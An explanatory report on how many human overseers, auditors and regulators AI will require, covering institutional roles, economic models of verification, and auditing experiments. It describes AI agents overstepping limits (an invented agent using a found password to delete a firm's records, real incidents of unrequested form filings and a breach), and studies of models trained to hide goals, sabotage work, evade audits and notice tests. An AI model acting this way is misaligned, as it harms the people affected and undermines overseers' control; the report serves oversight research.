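# Human oversight, auditing and regulatory staff in a world with transformative AI: how many will be needed, and can they be found?

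## What counts as human oversight of AI, and who does it today?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work of checking what AI systems and their makers do, with some power to correct or stop them. In the narrow sense, one person watches one system, such as a doctor who reads a machine's diagnosis before passing it to the patient. In the wider sense, oversight includes institutions outside AI companies, such as laboratories that test new models, regulators, auditors, accident investigators and courts. All of them need trained people. If AI comes to do most cognitive work, governments will have to work out how much of this checking machines can do, how many people it still requires, and whether enough trained people exist.

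Transformative AI is the usual name for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the term this way in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and added a more detailed test. AI would probably qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a change. It would also qualify if it could do the tasks behind most full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour. A technology such as AI surveillance or autonomous weapons would also count if it became the main driver of such a change.

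In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that readers often took the term to mean something much smaller than intended. Some economists prefer a numerical definition. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports one by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, under which AI is transformative if it raises total factor productivity growth (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) to at least three to five times its historical rate. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four earlier definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. For staffing, Karnofsky's test about jobs matters most. If AI can do most paid tasks for what human labour costs, it can presumably do much of the checking too, and the number of human checkers then depends on which checks people have a reason to keep doing themselves.

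Today's testers and the newest laws focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Legislators have preferred numerical thresholds that lawyers can check. An Illinois law of July 2026 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The choice affects workload because more models cross a fixed computing threshold each year until someone amends it, whereas a capability threshold moves with the technology.

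*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions for an overseer to be effective: causal power over the outcome, epistemic access (knowing enough about the system and the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions are meant for individual overseers, but the first two are just as useful for comparing institutions, because few institutions have plenty of both.

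### Five roles and one accident

Five roles carry most of the institutional work. These are the main bodies behind them in late 2026:

- Institute testers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside a government department, and at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- Regulators include the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and a few US state authorities such as the Attorney General of Illinois.
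- Independent auditors have no established profession yet; private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research come closest, assessing models by agreement with developers.
- Incident investigators have no standing agency for AI, though a US bill that DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* would set up a board.
- Judges of AI conduct sit in the ordinary courts.

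An invented case shows how the roles differ. A freight company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a browser, to reconcile its bills with those of a warehouse firm. The agent runs on a frontier developer's model. One night the warehouse firm's billing page stops responding. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old email, logs in to the warehouse firm's server and runs a clean-up script that deletes nine days of stock records. The warehouse firm closes for three days and loses $4 million.

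Similar incidents have happened in practice, with milder results. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed a total of 20 incomplete visa applications there in two separate months.

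In the warehouse case, the tester works months before the accident. Testers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might build a mock company network, give the model a routine task, block the obvious way of finishing it, leave a password within reach, and count how many times in 500 runs the model uses the password. The tester decides what makes a fair test and how much to conclude from the count. This work requires early access to the model, a lot of computing power, and an unusual mix of skills. CAISI looks for software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, and people who know how to validate a measurement. Government testers can also use intelligence agencies' knowledge of threats, which private checkers mostly cannot. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the British and American institutes has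 found safety problems that developers then fixed. However, the institutes could not have ordered those fixes, and developers work with CAISI voluntarily.

An auditor examines the company as well as the model. Suppose a developer has publicly promised that its staff review every case in which the model, during internal use, logs in with a password that nobody gave it. The auditor reads the internal logs, interviews the review team and finds that it looked at 12 of 90 cases. Testing the model on a mock network would not have revealed this. This work is called verification, which means checking whether a system behaves as its makers intended or whether their claims about it are true. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also evaluate the company's practices against outside standards, and to have access to training processes, governance records and other non-public material.

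The auditor judges whether the company's claims are well supported but cannot compel it to do anything, so the audit's value depends entirely on the auditor's reputation. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for disclosure of financial ties and for cooling-off periods when people move between auditing and industry. The job requires expertise in auditing, machine learning, information security and corporate governance. Where one organisation lacks some of this expertise, they suggest using subcontractors or forming a consortium.

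Once the stock records are gone, an investigator has to find out what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. In the warehouse case, a system factor could be training that rewarded finishing the task over respecting limits. A contextual factor could be the freight company giving the agent access to a mailbox it didn't need for the task. A cognitive error could be the agent misreading an instruction to "clear up discrepancies" as permission to delete. To tell which of these contributed, the investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools. Three companies hold that evidence and each has something to lose, so the investigator also needs the power to make them keep it and hand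 it over. The work requires skills in computer forensics and model research, and a crash investigator's habit of examining the organisation behind the final mistake.

Aviation separates incident investigation from rule-making. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and the Federal Aviation Administration makes rules afterwards (*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, 2025). *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them. AI has reporting rules but little independent investigation. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) notes that the EU does not require an outside investigation after a serious incident. In California, the warehouse accident might not be reportable. *Open Problems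 in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says that loss of control of a model counts there only if it causes death or bodily injury, whereas the EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property. According to GovAI, when OpenAI agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Californian officials said the event fell below the state's reporting threshold.

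A regulator decides whether a company broke its legal duties and what it must change, and the order protects every customer of the model, not just one warehouse. The European AI Office has the fullest powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). These powers are backed by fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may evaluate a model only to check compliance when the documents have proved insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A regulator's staff must be able to build a legal case and tell a full technical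 answer from an evasive one, so the Office's staff includes technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists and economists, according to the Commission's *European AI Office* page.

None of this compensates the warehouse firm. A judge decides whether the $4 million falls on the freight company that deployed the agent, the developer that built the model, or the warehouse firm itself, whose administrator once emailed a working password. The judge needs evidence that each side has had a chance to contest, the power to summon witnesses and enforce an order, and enough technical knowledge to weigh rival experts' testimony. An investigator's report is a poor substitute for contested evidence, since people talk more freely to investigators when their words will not decide who pays. Under the Illinois law, the accuser and the judge are separate. Levi and colleagues note that only the Attorney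 General can enforce it, by civil action, with penalties of up to $1 million for an initial violation and $3 million for each later one. The warehouse firm would therefore have to sue under ordinary contract or negligence law. In the EU, the European Commission imposes the fine itself, and the developer can challenge it in the EU's courts.

### Needed, required and funded posts

Demand for overseers can mean three things, leaving aside how much of this work AI could take over. Needed posts are those that would be necessary for safety, required posts are those the law implies, and funded posts are those someone pays for.

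In an invented country, 400 companies run high-risk AI agents, and a new law requires a yearly inspection of each company. If an inspection takes 50 working days and an inspector works 200 days a year, the country needs 400 × 50 ÷ 200 = 100 full-time inspectors, though the law doesn't specify a number. Parliament votes €4.5 million, which pays for 30 inspectors at €150,000 each, including overheads. The agents change every few months, so the country's engineers advise three inspections a year, which would take 300 inspectors.

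With 30 inspectors, each company is inspected about once every three years and four months. The minister can truthfully announce that every funded post is filled, and a student choosing a career will find only 30 jobs. Yet meeting the statute would take 70 more inspectors, and an engineer would put the shortfall at 270. These figures also differ in certainty. The number of funded posts is set out in a budget, while the number required by statute depends on a guess about how long an inspection takes. The number needed depends on a judgement about risk, which people will dispute, and on how quickly findings go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

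Actual governments have the same gaps, though figures are rare. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study that includes interviews about AI governance in North Carolina, found that an existing office could take on an inventory of the state's AI systems, while a complaint process with real authority would need new staff and legal standing. In its own plan, the state referred to realigning existing funding. Illinois has done more to match duties with money. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, and it lets the state agency that administers the law charge developers for the agency's costs. Governments can also fund oversight that the law doesn't require. The US government pays CAISI's testers, although no law requires developers to submit their models.

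### Why headcount is a poor measure of state capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. *Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities* (2025), drawing on earlier work in public administration, describes it as a set of competencies, resources and institutional structures. For AI oversight, it consists mainly of staff, money, access and authority, and a shortage of one is hard to make up with more of another.

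In Illinois, auditors will see a developer's confidential material from 2028, but the state will receive a redacted report, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full version. Hiring more analysts would not give the state access to the redacted material. The UK's AI Security Institute lists pre-deployment access to leading models and priority use of public supercomputers among its resources, but it lists no power to stop a release. The European AI Office can restrict a model's sale, but Christoph judges it badly under-resourced for the task.

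A headcount that adds lawyers, economists and administrators together also doesn't show what the staff know. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that Europe's staff shortage is especially acute in expertise on AI agents, the systems in the warehouse case. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) sensibly grades an oversight body's independence and legal authority separately from its funding, staffing and expertise.

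Bank supervision offers a warning about giving supervisors authority without the competence to use it. Under the Basel II rules, internationally active banks had to disclose their internal risk models and demonstrate compliance. Supervisors had the documents and the legal standing, but according to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), they lacked the technical ability to judge whether the models did what the banks claimed, and the consequences became visible only in the financial crisis of 2008.

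## Does cheap machine work raise or lower the need for human checkers?

If AI does most cognitive work at low cost, there will be far more output to check, but machines may also be able to do more of the checking. Two recent economic models differ on which effect is larger. In one, human checking becomes the scarcest input in the economy, while in the other, growth eventually no longer depends on human work of any kind, including checking. Both models are theoretical and neither estimates how many human checkers will be needed, but they help show what that number depends on.

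### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task in an economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do more or less any work a person can.) The cost of automating a task is

c_A = H / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

H is the task's difficulty, measured as information entropy. It is high when a good result depends on many things that are hard to measure, as in business strategy. K_C is the stock of computing power. A is public knowledge, such as published papers and open-source models, and K_IP is firms' private knowledge, such as logs of unusual cases. Growth in computing power or knowledge makes automation cheaper.

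The cost of having a person verify the result is

c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm

Here w is the expert's wage and t_fb is the feedback time, which is how long it takes to find out whether a result is good. A compiler reveals a programming error in milliseconds, but it may take years to find out whether a venture capital investment was good. S_nm is the checker's stock of experience in work that nobody has yet learned to measure. Experienced people can often foresee how something will turn out, which in effect shortens the feedback time. The checker is responsible for any hidden error until it surfaces, and the cost includes that responsibility as well as the hours of reading, so a check can be expensive even if the reading takes an afternoon.

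A firm automates a task if the cost of doing so, c_A, is below the wage, and it can afford to check the result if the cost of checking, c_H, is below its budget for the check, B. The share of tasks that meet the first condition is m_A, and the share that meet the second is m_H. The measurability gap is Δm = m_A − m_H. The verifiable share, s_v, is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. In the model, only verified machine work adds to real output. The rest uses up resources and produces results that look good on the available metrics but may not be what anyone wanted.

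This example uses invented numbers. An economy has five tasks, with difficulties of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and each task's feedback time equals its difficulty. The wage is 10, experience is 2, the checking budget is 25, and K_C × (A + K_IP) is 0.5.

| Difficulty and feedback time | Cost to automate | Cost to automate with four times the compute | Cost to check | Cost to check with twice the experience |
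|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 40 | 20 |
| 16 | 32 | 8 | 80 | 40 |

At the start, the three easiest of the five tasks cost less than the wage to automate and less than 25 to check. They are both automatable and verifiable, so the gap is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. If computing power quadruples, all five tasks become automatable. The formula for checking does not include compute, so only three tasks are still verifiable and the gap is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The tasks of difficulty 8 and 16 are now cheap enough to automate but too expensive to check, which puts them in what Catalini and colleagues call the Runaway Risk Zone. If experience then doubles at the same wage, every checking cost halves, four tasks are verifiable, and the gap falls to 0.2.

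The condition "at the same wage" matters because, as Catalini and colleagues warn, the pay of the best checkers may rise faster than their efficiency. If experience doubled but the wage tripled to 30, the five checks would cost 7.5, 15, 30, 60 and 120. The firm could afford only two of them, so hiring better people could reduce how much it checks.

The gap is also only a rough measure of danger, as the paper acknowledges, because it subtracts one total from another. Suppose three of the five tasks are automatable and three are verifiable, but only one is both. The gap is zero, yet two tasks can be automated but not verified.

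### When compute sets the value of human work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, makes two assumptions. Researchers eventually learn how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. For any kind of work ω, the quantity done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω)

L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to the work, and α is the compute that replaces one unit of labour. If it takes 50 units of compute to reproduce an hour of an inspector's work, then 100 units do the work of two inspector-hours. Total output is

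Y = F({X(ω)})

where F combines the quantities of all kinds of work. Restrepo leaves F general but assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every kind of work doubles output.

The model classes work as either a bottleneck or supplementary. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while both stay within bounds. Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include energy, logistics, national security, policing and the reduction of existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Testing frontier models for catastrophic dangers presumably belongs in this group. The supplementary examples include judicial work, hospitality and design. Restrepo calls all these examples only illustrative.

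AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work. Suppose only people did safety testing and computers did everything else. Compute would keep growing but the number of testers would not, so an extra hour of testing would become more and more valuable. Eventually it would be worth more than the compute needed to replace it, and machines would start testing too.

People can still work alongside the machines, but their wages converge to the value of the compute that could do their work. If a unit of compute produces $2 of output, the inspector above earns 50 × $2 = $100 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Ten such inspectors are equivalent to 500 units of compute, so their share of all income falls from half in an economy with 500 other units to 0.5 percent in one with 99,500. People may keep doing all of the supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the compute. *A Yale economist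 says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this as Restrepo's forecast for most jobs, but Restrepo's paper describes it only as a possibility.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question several of these steps in *Discussion*, a published response. Some work has value because a person does it. Nobody would watch computers compete in place of athletes, for example, and it is hard to say how much compute would replace an athlete. Human oversight may be partly like this, if people accept certain decisions only from other people. However, Thompson and colleagues show that growth could continue without automating such work, as long as an extra unit of it never becomes extremely valuable. Their argument therefore allows for human overseers without implying that growth depends on them.

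They also doubt the assumption of constant returns. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth no matter what AI can do, and people tend to want different things as they get richer, such as more healthcare and education. If richer societies also wanted more assurance that their machines were safe, demand for checking could grow faster than output.

Their point about timing matters most for staffing, because an argument about the economy's long-run limit is a poor guide to how many inspectors a government should hire in 2028. Automating a task can be technically possible long before it saves money. They cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That estimate covers one technology and may not carry over to checking text, code or research.

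### Can machines do the checking?

The two models differ most in how they combine people and machines. Restrepo adds them together, so enough compute can replace any amount of human labour. Catalini and colleagues multiply them. In their model, effective labour is

L_E = (human steering and checking)^(1−a) × (measurable work)^a

where a is a number between 0 and 1, and measurable work includes the verified work of machines. If human checking falls to zero, so does output. The choice between adding and multiplying comes down to one premise, which is whether machines can do the checking as well as the work. Restrepo assumes that they can, since checking is one more kind of work with a finite α.

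Catalini and colleagues do allow for AI checkers, and their own formula shows how much depends on the premise. With AI checkers available, the cost of verification becomes the cheaper of two options:

c_H* = min(w × t_fb / S_nm, ξ / K_C)

where ξ is the amount of computation that a check takes. Suppose that, after compute has quadrupled in the five-task economy, an AI check of any task costs 15. People are still the cheaper checkers for the two easiest tasks, at 5 and 10, and AI can check the other three within the budget. If compute quadruples again, the AI check costs 3.75 and is cheaper than a person for every task. The gap closes and human checkers lose their jobs, much as they stop being necessary in Restrepo's model.

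Catalini and colleagues reply that this would create false confidence. An AI checker built like the system it checks will tend to have the same blind spots, so it may miss the errors that most need catching. They represent this with a multiplier on the rate at which AI systems drift away from what people intended. They assume that the multiplier is much greater than 1 but do not estimate it. The multiplier also applies to the measurability gap, so it has no effect if AI checks bring the measured gap to zero. The argument works only if drift depends on what people themselves can check, even when the AI checkers find no errors.

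Restrepo's model treats any weakness of machines as a higher α, so its defenders could argue for spending more compute on checking. That would help if the extra checkers made different mistakes, but not if they all made the same one. The next section covers experiments on how often AI checkers share the errors of the systems they check.

Part of the scarcity claim is true by definition, because Catalini and colleagues define human checking as the checks that no one has yet turned into measurements. Once a check becomes a measurement, such as an automatic test of a program, they count it as ordinary work that machines can do. They also expect human checking to shrink, because experts' corrections of machines become training data that makes the experts easier to replace. So even in their model, a particular kind of checker may be scarce for only a few years.

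Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, takes a position between the two. In Gan's model, some evaluation work stays human however capable AI becomes, because people cannot fully hand over certification and legal liability. The share of output that gets checked is

φ = m + (1 − m) × V / (κ × G)

up to a maximum of 1. Here m is the share of checking that machines can do at any scale, V is the available human capacity, G is the number of outputs, and κ is the human time that each output takes. In Gan's example, machines can do 20 percent of the checking and there are enough people for half of the human part. The checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If output doubles and nobody hires, it falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. If machines can do all the checking, it stays at 1.

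Gan's formula also gives a simple way to count staff, because checking everything takes G × κ hours of human time. A thousand reports that each need two hours of human checking take 2,000 hours, a little over one full-time job. If the number of reports grows tenfold while machines cut the human time to 12 minutes each, the total stays the same. The need for checkers therefore rises when output grows faster than machines reduce the human time per item, and falls when it grows more slowly. Neither rate is known for most oversight work, and both probably differ a lot between tasks. Counting how often an agent misuses a password in a test can be almost fully automated, while finding out whether a company's staff feel free to report problems is much harder to speed up.

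Labour statistics don't yet show whether cheap machine work raises or lowers the need for human checkers. Gan scored 19,265 descriptions of work tasks by whether they involve producing something or judging it. US white-collar occupations that involve more producing grew more slowly in every period examined since 2012. This pattern did not detectably change after 2022, though the test could have detected only a large change. Because the pattern began before generative AI, it is weak evidence that AI is moving people into checking.

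Both models could be right at different times. Restrepo expects that if AI advances in sudden jumps, workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do will earn large wage premiums until machines can do the last of those tasks. Human checkers could therefore be scarce and well paid for a period, then become unnecessary. For someone deciding whether to train as a checker, how long that period lasts matters more than whether the job eventually disappears.

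### Posts that the law creates

A legislature can require a human checker whether or not a machine could do the job, and the EU's AI Act is the main example. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that under Article 14, people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, resist trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. High-risk uses include decisions about hiring, credit, education and the administration of justice. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for a separate group of systems.

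Military rules can be stricter. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, describes a defence surveillance case in which national law makes a human responsible for lethal decisions, however capable the technology is.

Such laws create posts under either model, but the number depends on how many people the law requires per system. Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. Suppose a country has 1,000 high-risk systems that run day and night, and a full-time overseer works 1,600 hours a year. If each system needs one person watching it at all times, the country needs 1,000 × 8,760 ÷ 1,600 = 5,475 overseers. If one person can responsibly watch 100 systems at once, it needs 55. Either ratio could be a reasonable reading of the same duty, depending on the kind of system, so regulators' guidance on what counts as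 effective oversight could change the number of posts a hundredfold.

In Restrepo's terms, a legal requirement for a human sets α to infinity for that work, because no amount of compute may replace the person. Restrepo doesn't analyse this case, but the consequences follow from the definitions. If the law requires one overseer for every 100 systems, the number of systems can grow only as fast as the number of overseers. Oversight becomes a bottleneck that machines cannot remove, and overseers' wages rise with demand. If the law instead requires one responsible officer per company, however many systems the company runs, the number of posts and their wages hardly grow. Lawmakers would also face strong pressure to relax the first kind of rule.

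The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, has a rule that ties the number of reviewers to the number of submissions. Few staffing plans for AI oversight try to match checkers to workload in this way. Since 2025, each submission must have an author who registers as a reviewer. Gan reports that the conference received 1,565 reviewed submissions in 2019 and 19,474 in 2026. The number of reviews rose 16-fold over that period, and the number per paper has stayed near four since 2021, partly because of the rule. The average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers became slightly less confident in their judgements. Almost all of that decline came before the rule, so the rule probably didn't cause it.

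Filling a mandated post may still produce little checking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 survey by Green of 41 government policies that required human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, and that the policies can make flawed systems look legitimate. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that Article 14 relies on an overseer being able to follow what an AI agent is doing in real time and halt or reverse it, which is often difficult. An employer could fill all 55 posts in the example and still not catch an agent that deletes records overnight. Whether a post adds any safety depends on training, tools and a realistic workload.

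### Need without paid demand

Where no law requires a checker, firms may use AI systems without checking them. This is a serious objection to any forecast that AI will create many oversight jobs, and Catalini and colleagues largely agree with it. In their model, firms automate work in the Runaway Risk Zone because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the harm. The amount a firm will pay for checking depends on how much of that harm it has to cover.

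The five-task economy also shows how liability rules can change spending on checkers even when the technology stays the same. Suppose each unchecked task causes 100 in harm on average, and a check would prevent all of it. If the firm bears a quarter of the harm, it will pay up to 25 per check, the budget used above, so it checks three tasks and spends 5 + 10 + 20 = 35. If liability rules make it bear half the harm, it checks four tasks and spends 75. If it bears all the harm, it checks all five and spends 155. If it bears only 4 percent, it checks nothing, although society would gain from all five checks.

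Firms can also avoid hiring checkers by not using AI at all. The model of Catalini and colleagues tests the cost of automation and the cost of checking separately and never adds them up. If we add them, and assume that work done by people needs no extra check, then at the starting prices only the easiest task is worth automating with a full check, at 2 + 5 = 7 against a wage of 10. For the task of difficulty 4, the machine and its checker together cost 28. *The Checking Problem* (2026) describes something similar in regulated companies. An AI tool pays for itself even if people review everything, provided that checking costs much less than producing, as when software extracts fields from documents. If checking costs nearly as much as making the decision, the tool doesn't pay for itself, so the firm keeps the people who do the work and doesn't need separate checkers.

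Firms can also automate the checking. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes companies having AI systems check one another, with people reviewing only uncertain or high-stakes cases. When a person does review the work, the review may be shallow. In the model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), each further step of checking takes more effort than the last. Obvious errors are easy to find, but recalculating a result independently or consulting an expert takes a lot of effort. A worker who has to make that effort personally has reason to stop early.

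The objection is therefore mostly right about voluntary demand. It is weaker in industries where failure is already expensive for the firm, which is why Catalini and colleagues expect healthcare, finance and defence to keep hiring expert checkers. It fails where the law requires a particular check, as with the yearly audits in Illinois. In Europe, liability puts less pressure on firms than the Commission once planned. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025 and has not replaced it. Until late 2027, private contracts will mostly decide whether a high-risk system has a real human backup.

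The amount of AI output is therefore a poor starting point for staffing forecasts. Liability rules, legal mandates and public budgets are better guides to how many posts someone will pay for. Catalini thinks that limiting AI to assisting human workers is unlikely to last under competitive pressure, and that policy should instead build checking into how firms use AI, according to an article by MIT Sloan, his business school.

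There is also an economic case for publicly funded checking, such as that done by the US and UK institutes, even if firms do some checking themselves. One firm's checks produce tools, precedents and safety knowledge that also benefit its competitors, so each firm spends less on checking than would be best for everyone. But stricter liability, which would create more private posts, could make public posts harder to fill. Catalini and colleagues expect the best experts to gather in a few firms with enough capital to insure the work of AI systems, and those firms would compete with regulators and institutes for the same people.

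## How well do people and AI systems check AI?

The number of staff needed depends partly on how often a skilled person finds a fault in an AI system, how often an AI checker finds it alone, and whether the two do better together. Researchers have begun to measure this with auditing games, in which one group builds a model with a known fault and another group looks for it. Medicine has much larger studies of people working with AI, although a scan, unlike a language model, doesn't behave differently when someone examines it.

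### Auditing games with a known answer

Anthropic ran a blind auditing exercise with human researchers in 2025. A "red team" trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and keep it secret, and teams of auditors then tried to identify the goal. Unlike real audits, the exercise had a definite right answer. But it is a poor way to measure how good human auditors are, as Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains. A team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer, auditors differ in skill, and recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful result is close to impossible. The exercise therefore could not produce a reliable success rate for skilled people, which would be the most useful figure for planning staff numbers.

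AI auditors can repeat the same auditing game any number of times from the same starting point. Anthropic built three of them in 2025. One, an investigator agent, could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internals. It found the hidden goal in 13 percent of attempts, and tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent.

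That gain is smaller than it looks, because four independent attempts, each with a 13 percent chance of success, would include at least one success 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). If "many" means more than four, either the copies made similar mistakes or the pooling step missed some right answers. Anthropic also used the same game to develop the agent, so the success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

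The other two agents had narrower jobs. One wrote and ran evaluations for a behaviour that a researcher had specified, and in 88 percent of runs its evaluation could tell a model with the behaviour from one without it. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying, and found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. It also produced many possibly worrying transcripts that a person had to review. One reader commented under the post that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, deliberately poor research and code written only to pass its tests.

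In *AuditBench*, a broader test from March 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess when asked. An investigator agent then audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It succeeded about 37 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and more than 50 percent of the time with the best tools, in which a second AI wrote a wide variety of prompts for the model.

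The scoring was generous, because the agent could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. In a real audit, someone would have to follow up all ten. Success also depended heavily on how the hidden behaviour got into the model and how strongly the model had been trained not to disclose it. The success rate therefore applies to a particular auditor and a particular kind of model, so a government can't simply multiply it by the number of models it expects to test.

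It is still unclear how much auditors gain from access to a model's internals. In the 2025 game, searching the model's training data and using tools that read its internal states were both key to the agents' wins. Across the 56 models, such tools gave mixed results and helped mainly with easier targets, although the gains were sometimes very large. On one group of models that quietly argued against AI regulation, the agent succeeded 88 percent of the time with the best of these tools and never without it. Outside auditors will usually need the developer's cooperation to use these tools.

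Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agents often failed to use good evidence. They would use a productive tool five or ten times and then go back to chatting. They followed false leads, and sometimes saw the hidden behaviour but dismissed it as incidental. These are failures of judgement, which suggests that a person directing the agents might help a lot.

### One person and an AI auditor

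In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested that combination at Anthropic. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless models for comparison. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

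Bowman classified all five models correctly, with more than 97 percent confidence about each saboteur. The automated auditor's reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of them, because all five models behaved erratically in other ways. Bowman found the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

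This is the closest thing to a measurement of labour saved. Assuming five minutes per transcript, a person would need 175 hours, or more than four working weeks, to read all 2,100, and could read only 24 in two hours. The AI auditor therefore cut the reading by about 99 percent, and having a person read the remaining 1 percent raised the number of saboteurs caught from one to three. The two hours don't include writing the scenarios, though, and a real audit would also have had to follow up some warning signs from the harmless models.

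Nobody trained the saboteurs in this experiment to hide, so a more careful one might have evaded both the person and the machine. On the other hand, Treutlein and colleagues note that the automated scores alone would have identified the saboteurs if the harmless models had been as well behaved as the Claude models then on sale. The experiment was also a single game, played by one expert who helped write the study, and less experienced staff might do worse.

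### What Petri automates

The automated auditor in that game was an internal version of Petri, which Anthropic released publicly in October 2025. A person writes a short "seed instruction" describing a situation. An auditor model then plays the users and simulates the tools that the tested model uses, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri* announcement reports that a first run, on 14 frontier models with 111 seed instructions, brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse.

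Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number of seed instructions to 181. With two auditor models, this produced 362 transcripts for each model under test. Three judges from different developers scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per model. Anthropic says it has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, in May 2026. Outside testers can therefore now test Claude with a tool that Anthropic doesn't control.

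According to Anthropic, Petri automates building the test environment, running the model, reading the transcripts and adding up the results. People still decide what to look for. Anthropic says that when they write seed instructions, they spend most of the time listing possible behaviours and scenarios, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They then read transcripts to check that Petri's auditor behaved as intended, and rewrite the instructions if it didn't.

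Much of this human work now goes into keeping models from detecting that they are in a test. Petri 2.0 added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and staff revised the older scenarios by hand. On Claude models, the two changes together cut signs of test awareness by a median of 47 percent. But making a test more realistic can also weaken it. Some models took fewer surprising actions of their own after the changes, probably because the cues meant to prompt those actions had become too subtle for them to detect.

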